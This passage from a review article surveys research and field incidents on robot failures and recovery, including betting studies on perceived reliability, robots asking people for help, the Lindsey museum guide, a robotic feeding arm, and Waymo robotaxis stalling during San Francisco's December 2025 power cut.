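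It is also unclear whether people want different responses to different failures. The paper's discussion reports no significant difference between failure types, but its conclusion reports that preferences varied. Batra and colleagues warn that the recovery people prefer may not work best. For example, people might find an item faster with speech and a light on the correct drawer than with speech alone, even if few ask for the combination.

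### Bets on a robot that has just failed

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, used bets instead of a questionnaire to measure confidence in a robot. They showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that had to put a disposable water bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet on either the robot or a coin toss, and lost $2 of their $10 payment if the bet failed. They also rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The choice and the rating together give a score from −5 (very confident in choosing the coin) to +5 (very confident in choosing the robot).

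Each group saw a different first video, which showed a success, one of five failures, or one of those failures followed by a success. The table gives the average change in score from the bet before this video to the bet after it.

| What the robot did | Video ended with the failure | Robot then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: pushed the bottle without grasping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse: froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
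| Mistake: put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Mistake: put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake: put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| No failure | | +1.31 |

The slip is an error in execution. The mistakes are closer to putting a whole tomato on the bread, because the robot moves smoothly but does the wrong thing. The lapse resembles the arm stopping over the sandwich. If the pattern holds for missing rules, people will see a robot that stops silently as less reliable than one that carries on and does the wrong thing, even when stopping is safer.

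The evidence for this ranking is weak. The difference between the five failures had a p-value of 0.034, which rose to 0.068 after the researchers corrected for running several tests, just above their threshold of 0.05. Of the participants whose video ended with the thermos mistake, 42% thought the robot had succeeded, which partly explains the thermos result. The bets also measure only whether people expect the robot to succeed, not how bad a failure would be for them, and in a real home, throwing away someone's thermos is worse than leaving a bottle on the table.

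Confidence recovered quickly when the robot later succeeded, without an apology or explanation from the robot. After two more videos in which it succeeded, 95% of participants bet on it with a confidence of at least 3. People whose first video had ended in failure still scored slightly lower on average, at 3.88 compared with 4.58 for the others. Confidence is harder to restore when a rule is missing, because a robot that cannot slice will fail again with the next whole tomato.

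### When the robot asks

Bets cannot show whether people will get up and help. *Help, Anyone?* (Bajones, Weiss and Vincze, 2016) tested this with 19 pairs of people who built Lego models at separate desks. A robot called Hobbit, which a researcher controlled from the next room, showed them building instructions and carried bricks between them.

The robot worked normally for the first model. While the pair built the second, every other movement went wrong and the robot said what it needed, for example, "I'm stuck. Please push me away from the obstacle." It worked normally again for the third model.

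Participants met all 112 requests for help, but one pair did nothing after several requests and called the experimenter, who told them to follow the robot's instructions. Helping was easy because the requests were specific, a push was enough, and participants had already seen the experimenter push the robot. They also needed the robot to finish their models. People can be very willing to help under these conditions, but this result is probably close to an upper limit.

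While helping the robot, participants accidentally pressed its bumper several times, which briefly locked its brakes. When the robot failed in a way the researchers had not planned, participants tried the instructions it had given them earlier.

The person who had last given the robot a command helped in 90% of cases, and the person closest to it helped in 79%, though these were often the same person. Bajones and colleagues suggest that a robot should first ask whoever gave the last command, if the command was recent, and then whoever is nearest. The sandwich robot would first ask the person who ordered the sandwich.

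Frequent requests soon became annoying, especially when the robot needed help on its last trip. Participants rated its intelligence at about 3.7 out of 5 on average before the failures, about 3.4 during them, and 3.8 afterward. The changes were not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real drop. At the end, 24 of the 38 participants could not imagine having the robot at home at all. Only two of them gave its failures as the reason, and most said it did nothing they needed. Willingness to help a robot is therefore poor evidence that someone wants to own it.

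### When the robot does not ask

People were much more hesitant with a robot that failed without asking for anything. *Helping or watching it happen* (2026) analyses 26 short clips, nearly all of unplanned failures, selected from video of 17 people playing tic-tac-toe against a humanoid robot called Epi. Epi marked its squares with balls but had no sensors in its hands, so when it failed to pick up a ball, it still moved its empty hand to the square and opened it. The person opposite had to decide what to do about this silent failure.

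One participant started to reach for the ball, then stopped when a researcher's hand came out from behind a curtain to move it. When Epi failed again, she waited and asked the researcher, "should I help him?" Another reached towards the ball, hesitated, and picked it up only after the researcher said he could. A third leaned forward and back several times before pulling the ball out from under Epi's hand without touching the robot. All three noticed the failure and seemed willing to help but were unsure whether they were allowed to.

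Others were less hesitant. One participant rolled a dropped ball under Epi's moving hand towards the right square. Another didn't help, but worked out from the empty-handed movement which move Epi was attempting and played as if it had been made, placing her own ball where it would have stopped Epi from winning. This kept the game going, but nobody corrected the failure.

Pauses were ambiguous too. For another experiment, the researchers had programmed Epi to hold its hand above the board for 4 or 10 seconds on some turns. They note that this could look like thinking, unless Epi dropped the ball during the pause. Similarly, someone who sees the sandwich arm stopped over the bread may wait for it to continue.

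Hobbit's users helped every time, while Epi's often hesitated. The most obvious difference is that Hobbit told people what was wrong and what to do. But the studies also used different robots and tasks, and people may feel freer to help an assistant than an opponent. The researchers selected the clips for their interesting reactions, so the clips cannot show how often people helped. The researchers also relied partly on their own interpretation of participants' faces and movements to judge what they felt or intended.

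### Where the findings conflict

The studies disagree on how much failure harms people's opinion of a robot. Batra and colleagues found that failed attempts were much less pleasant than successful ones. Violette and colleagues found that a slip sharply reduced confidence but that success soon restored it. Bajones and colleagues found no significant change in ratings of intelligence or likability. In *To Err is Robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues programmed a robot to make mistakes to study how people rated it. *Helping or watching it happen* cites their work when discussing contradictory findings that errors sometimes make a robot more likable but can reduce trust and performance.

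These results may be compatible, because the researchers measured different things. Someone can be annoyed when a robot fails, like it anyway at the end of the session, and still not bet on it.

Findings on explanations also conflict. Explanations made a large difference to participants who read the vignettes, but the robot in the betting experiment regained people's confidence without one. This is probably because the robot in the videos eventually did what it was supposed to do, while the robots in the vignettes did something else. A robot that drops a slice of tomato and picks up another doesn't need to explain what it did, but if it uses cucumber instead, the owner may think it has made a mistake unless it explains the substitution.

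The vignette readers also disliked inaction, yet people in the follow-up interviews wanted the robot to stop when there was a safety risk. The inactive robot in the vignettes said nothing, whereas the interviewees wanted a robot in a dangerous situation to report the problem and wait for an answer. An experiment comparing silent stopping, stopping with an explanation and automatic repair could test whether the robot's silence explains the different reactions.

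### From the study to a person's own home

Vignettes let researchers compare responses to exactly the same event, including events too dangerous to stage. But the reader is told the whole story, including the wet paint, while an owner would find the groceries in the wrong place and have to work out why. Readers also don't have to clean up after the robot's mistake, so they may accept a repair that would irritate them if they did. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that vignettes can be less effective than studies based on people's real experiences.

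People who watch a video of a robot failing cannot step in. Violette and colleagues point out that someone who saw the robot pick up a stapler might stop it, leaving it no chance to succeed afterwards. The quick recovery in their experiment may therefore depend partly on people having to watch until the end.

Staged failures let researchers observe actual behaviour, but usually a researcher is nearby and the participant has little else to do. Hobbit's users could call the experimenter and Epi's could ask the researcher, while someone at home may have nobody to ask. But owners would not have to worry about spoiling an experiment, so some might help sooner. Many participants were also young. Those who played against Epi were aged 20 to 34, and three-quarters of Hobbit's users were students. Older people who need a robot's help may find it harder to push the robot or pick up what it drops.

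The sessions were also short. With the crash cart, frustration increased over about five attempts, and Hobbit's users became annoyed during a phase planned to last 20 minutes. Neither study lasted long enough to show whether people get used to helping or eventually switch the robot off.

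## Field deployments and incidents

A robot that works in public for months runs into problems that no researcher has staged, among people who have not agreed to take part in a study. The CoBot robots at Carnegie Mellon University were an early example. They ran errands in office buildings but had no arms, so they asked passers-by to press lift buttons and to load or unload objects. Their designers knew about this limitation in advance and planned for the robots to ask for help.

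*In-the-Wild Failures in a Long-Term HRI Deployment* (Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and Hanheide) describes a later project, STRANDS, whose robots first tried to recover on their own. A stuck robot could wait and try again, or reverse its last few seconds of movement. If neither worked, it asked anyone nearby to push it to a free area. About a third of all failures ended with a person helping.

### A guide robot in a museum

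Their paper is mainly about Lindsey, a robot that gives tours of an archaeological museum in Lincoln, England. Lindsey started work in 2018 and, when they wrote, had covered more than 1,300 km in more than 446 days of operation. They counted its failures from January 2019 to October 2022. Nearly all the technical failures happened while it was driving, the only physical movement in its job.

| Failure | What Lindsey asked for | Times | Someone helped | Help worked |
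|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper registered a collision | A slight push | 3,525 | 91% | 91% |
| Stuck near an obstacle with no route | Someone to drag it clear | 1,631 | 67% | 43% |
| Emergency button pressed | Someone to release the button | 340 | 49% | 49% |
| Lost track of its position | A member of staff to put it back on its charger | 121 | 32% | 6% |
| Inside an area that staff had closed | A member of staff to push it out | 44 | 34% | 0% |

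Both percentages are shares of all failures of that type. Overall, people helped in 80% of these 5,661 failures and solved 72% of them. An 80% rate is high for strangers on a day out; Hobbit's users met every request, but they were taking part in an experiment. The overall figures are misleading, though, because most of the failures were bumper presses, which any slight push resolved. Excluding bumper presses, people solved 41% of the failures.

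Del Duchetto and colleagues suggest that visitors helped more often when the request was simple. They group the emergency button with the bumper, and visitors helped more than 85% of the time for the two combined. But visitors released the button only half the time, although releasing it is about as simple as giving a push. Perhaps some had pressed the button to stop the robot and did not want it to move again, or had left before it asked for help.

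Requests that depended on a second person succeeded least often. When Lindsey lost track of its position, a visitor had to understand the request, find a member of staff and bring them over before the task ended, which happened in 7 of 121 cases. Staff may have rescued the robot later in many of the other cases, but a late rescue counts as unsuccessful.

The closed areas are the clearest example of a missing rule. Staff could close part of the gallery at any moment, for instance during a school visit, and the closure took effect at once. If Lindsey was already inside, it stopped, because it had no instruction for leaving an area where it was not allowed to drive. It then asked visitors to fetch someone to push it. In all 44 cases, it was still in the area when the task ended. A rule sending it to the nearest exit might have prevented many of these failures, although staff may not have wanted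 it moving among schoolchildren at all.

The log also contains 5,664 social failures, half of the 11,325 total. In 470 of them, visitors walked off mid-task, which Lindsey detected when nobody answered a question for a minute. In the other 5,194, visitors ended the interaction themselves. Lindsey had no way to recover from either. Some of these were probably not failures, since a visitor who has seen enough can reasonably end a tour.

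Del Duchetto and colleagues consider it worth asking for the harder kinds of help too, because successful help is more likely than no help. This is true when an obstacle blocks the robot (43% of requests got successful help and 33% got none). But for a lost position or a closed area, about two-thirds of requests got no help and very few led to a recovery. In the cost formula, *h* would be so low for these requests that messaging staff directly looks like a better choice.

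They also conclude that robots need to show more clearly when something is wrong, because untrained people often cannot tell a failing robot from a working one. They want classifications of failure to include social failures, and they want robots to learn from the help they get. In earlier work, Lindsey collected demonstrations from people in two situations where its navigation typically failed, and gradually learned to handle them. The museum figures do not show how much this reduced the number of requests for help.

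### Meals outside the laboratory

Unlike a museum visitor facing a stuck robot, someone who relies on a robot arm to eat has to deal with the problem or go hungry. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues tested an arm that feeds people with a fork. The user taps a piece of food on a phone or tablet and picks one of three suggested outlines. The arm skewers the food and, when the user is ready, brings it to their mouth. The user directs each stage and can pause, go back or retry at any time, whereas the feeding robot in the experiments on asking for help decided when to consult its user.

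Five people with motor impairments each used the robot to eat a meal of their choice in an office or conference room. A sixth person, a man with a spinal cord injury who had helped design the system, ate in a cafeteria. The robot picked up food in 137 of 182 attempts (75%). It succeeded in all 13 attempts with grilled chicken, but in only 4 of 12 with pasta and 4 of 17 with one participant's strawberries. Most of these misses were errors of execution, such as pasta rolling away from the fork or soft strawberries sliding off it.

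Apart from missed bites, users resolved 47 problems themselves, and researchers stepped in 24 times. One participant accounts for 22 of the 47, mostly because he had to close pop-ups and other pages that opened on his phone. Without him, users resolved 25 problems and researchers stepped in 21 times. Individual results varied just as much. One participant solved eight of his nine problems and another solved two of her twelve. (The paper's text gives these two shares the other way round, but its table and its list of events agree.)

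Users could fix a problem themselves when the app had a button for it. If none of the outlines matched the food they wanted, they tapped the food again, and if the arm stopped short of their mouth, they pressed "retry". The app had no button for a fork that had shifted in the gripper, a plate in an awkward place or crashed software, so the researchers dealt with those problems.

After the arm made some large, alarming swings, the team set it to reject any plan that exceeded a rotation limit. This left the arm with no usable plan at a later meal, when the only one it could find in time exceeded the limit. A researcher had to stop the program, raise the limit and restart it. During one of the earlier swings, the emergency button did not register when a researcher pressed it, so a colleague had to shut down the control software.

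### Ten meals at home

The man who had eaten in the cafeteria then used the robot at home for two meals a day over five days. He alternated between his wheelchair and his bed, so the relative positions of his face, the plate and the robot's arm kept changing. His laptop and the joystick he operates with his mouth left the arm little room. Windows and lamps caused reflections, and at one point the robot mistook a shiny patch on his forehead for a face. A caregiver solved that by putting a cap on him.

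In some light, the robot detected the user's face so poorly that he did not want it to approach on its own, so he steered the arm to his mouth himself. This took many separate movements, so he changed the arm's resting position until turning a single joint would bring the fork to him. He could then control the whole approach with one button. Nanavati and colleagues had not anticipated this use of the settings. It is one of the best examples of user-led recovery in the field, because the change stayed in the robot's settings and the user needed neither a programmer nor a new skill for the arm.

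He had to step in often. On its own, the robot picked up at least 80% of the bites in five of the ten meals and carried at least 80% to his mouth in six. He still found it "weirdly empowering" and managed to eat while watching television and alongside a caregiver. He had also hoped to eat while working, but the robot needed too much of his attention. Whatever he did, the arm approached at eye level, and he expected it to have difficulty with ramen. One caregiver thought the robot too limited for the foods he likes. He expected caregivers to go back to feeding him if the robot took too long to set up.

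These results probably show what is possible with an expert user. He had worked on the system and is an author of the paper, and researchers were present at every meal to set up the robot and monitor its software. Someone also cut the food into bite-sized pieces beforehand, so the robot never had to handle a whole tomato, which it had no way to cut up.

### Visitors nobody had planned for

In public places, people often create the situations that a robot's designers did not anticipate. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes a talking robot head that was placed in a large working church in the United Kingdom for three days. The robot could answer questions about the building's history and ask departing visitors to fill in a survey, in six languages. Blair walked around the church and took notes on people who did not behave as the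 design assumed.

The robot treated anyone who came close and looked at it as wanting to talk, so it spoke to visitors who only stared and never answered. Others stood in front of it to read a large sign about the research, and people who might have used the robot saw them and decided not to wait. Visitors who filmed their conversation held a phone in front of their face, which hid the expressions the robot relied on.

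The team had placed the microphone in front of the robot, closer to the person speaking, to get a cleaner recording. Visitors took it for a button or controller, so they tapped it and picked it up. The software uses the microphone's fixed shape and position to work out where a voice is coming from, so moving the microphone made speech harder to recognise.

In one case the designers did have a rule that the robot should end the conversation if a visitor kept straying from the subject of the church. The rule worked as intended with a group who were making increasingly off-topic remarks, but one of the group then called the robot "a whore", a reaction nobody had planned for.

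Blair and colleagues recommend simple measures, such as gluing the microphone down, labelling it and adding a small screen that shows what the robot has heard. They tested none of these. They describe ten types of visitor but give no counts, and the only record is one observer's notes, because they decided against video on ethical grounds. The pilot is therefore useful for finding gaps but does not show how common each one is.

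### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of them stopped in the road with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars follow a rule of treating a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. A car may also request a "confirmation check" from remote staff before it goes. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. In this larger power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but so many requested a check that staff could not keep up.

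Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a hearing of the city's supervisors that the cars had little trouble early in the power cut, The Voice of San Francisco reports. By evening they were reaching many more dark junctions, and the growing number of checks overloaded the remote staff.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20 people answer the cars' questions and each answer takes three minutes, so they can answer 400 questions an hour. On a normal evening the cars send 200 an hour, and hardly any car has to wait. In a power cut they send 600, so the backlog grows by 200 an hour. A car that sends a question after one hour has 200 ahead of it and waits half an hour. After two hours, the wait is an hour. A waiting car sends no new questions, which slows the growth, but it also blocks the cars behind it, and some of those may send questions of their own.

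If the cars asked a third fewer questions, there would be no backlog. The cost formula for asking leaves out backlogs because it considers only one robot and one question. For a fleet that shares its helpers, the formula would also have to account for how many other robots are asking at that moment, and a power cut makes them all ask at once.

The power cut also affected mobile phone service, Axios notes, which casts some doubt on Waymo's explanation. Waymo mentions only the backlog of requests from its cars, but a car with no connection would stop in much the same way as one waiting for a reply.

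### What the stopped cars did to the city

ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Most stops must therefore have ended without a retrieval, but even a short stop can do harm in the wrong place. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

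City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times to report the cars, and emergency staff were on hold for 53 minutes on at least one occasion, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Honig and Oron-Gilad had imagined much the same breakdown in their story about Maggie.

Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a *San Francisco Chronicle* story based on text messages, reports that the mayor resorted to texting Waymo's chief executive. At 4 p.m. the company told the newspaper that it was still operating. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor reported a car blocking a fire engine. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., but the mayor apparently did not learn this immediately. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive apologised for the "disconnect".

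The cars lacked a good rule for what to do when a request went unanswered. Autonomous cars generally stop when they are unsure (Fortune, 2025). One car stopped at a junction is usually a nuisance, but hundreds can block streets that ambulances need. Cars would do less harm if they sent their requests before reaching the junction and pulled over if no answer came. The company also seems to have had no rule for pausing the service once the backlog of requests reached a certain size, or to have set the limit too high.

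### What changed afterwards

Three days later, Waymo announced that it was updating all its cars with information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for emergency services. The update addresses the cause of the backlog, because cars with this information have less need to request human checks. But it also removes some of the checks that Waymo had added for safety, and the announcement contains no data on how well the cars cross dark junctions without them.

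Outside experts wanted regulation in addition to a software update. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters story, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon argues that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants federal rules for remote assistance, including backup staff for a catastrophic failure. California's two regulators were then looking into the incident, and one was drafting standards for remote drivers.

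Backup staff would help, but a company would have to pay people to wait for an event that might come once a year. Having the cars send fewer questions would cost less, but the cars would need to be right when they go ahead without asking. The company could also take cars off the road sooner, which would have been possible on 20 December and requires no new technology.

In 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had trouble in other unusual conditions. After the fireworks on 4 July, dozens got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a park by the Golden Gate Bridge (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Some ran out of power and had to be towed. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that the cars blocked traffic for hours, and *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann,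 2026) reports that the mayor took the matter to the state. In November, several cars stalled when heavy rain flooded streets (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026).

Dark traffic lights were not the main problem in either event, so the December update would have made little difference. Both events illustrate the qualification problem. Waymo can add rules for power cuts, low batteries in traffic jams and deep water, and each will help the next time that situation occurs. But by August its cars were running in 15 US cities and still meeting situations they had no rules for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

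GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* summarises, in Ukrainian, a *Fast Company* investigation that drew on hundreds of pages of records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. San Francisco's bus drivers had recorded more than 100 problems with Waymo cars. Police in Austin described cars that failed to recognise funeral processions or drove into areas the police had closed. Officers there have learned to knock on the window of an empty car to make it call for remote help. The mayor's office in San Francisco now considers the cars reliable in normal conditions but not in unusual ones, and the city keeps them away from large events with geofencing, which marks off areas on the cars' maps. This is a sensible response when nobody can list all the missing rules, but it only works for events whose time and place are known in advance, such as fireworks displays.

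These incidents have to be weighed against the cars' ordinary driving. Waymo publishes data showing that its cars cause far fewer serious injuries than human drivers. According to a CNN investigation summarised by Maxwell (2026) in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving, but they also disrupt emergency services and have close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A fleet can be safer than human drivers on average even if its cars sometimes all fail at the same time.

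### What the records leave out

The advantage of field records over every experiment described so far is that nobody chose the surprises. Their main weakness is that they contain only what a person noticed or a system detected. Lindsey's log covers seven kinds of failure that its software could detect. If the robot had stopped at one exhibit and described another, the log would show a successful tour. A robot's own records are likely to miss silent failures like this one. The feeding study avoided this problem because a researcher reviewed video of the six campus meals and marked every event, but that would be impractical for 446 days in a museum.

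None of these deployments had a control group. Nobody ran Lindsey for a year without letting it ask for help, so it is unclear in how many of its 4,099 successful rescues it could have recovered alone. The STRANDS robots tried to free themselves before asking and Lindsey mostly did not, but they worked in different buildings and had different faults, so comparing their figures would prove little. Human drivers in San Francisco faced the same dark junctions on the same evening, so a count of how often they blocked an ambulance would be a useful comparison.

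Much of the evidence on Waymo comes from the company itself. The 7,000 junctions it reports are successes, and without the number of attempts they are little help in estimating how often a car got stuck. At a state conference in January 2026, its representative said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but the company did not reveal how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). An article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society called on Waymo to be much more open about this and other incidents. News reports have the opposite bias, since they rarely cover cars that wait their turn at a dark junction.

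The evidence also comes from very few sites, mainly one museum, one church, one home, some university rooms and one city, and each had someone to call for help. Lindsey had museum staff, the feeding robot had its developers, and Waymo had remote staff and crews to fetch its cars. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, point out that private homes have very little technical support on site and often long gaps between carers' visits. They propose measuring how long a robot takes to recover from a fault, which none of the museum or church records include. In a home where the next visit is days away, recovery time could matter more than how often the robot fails.
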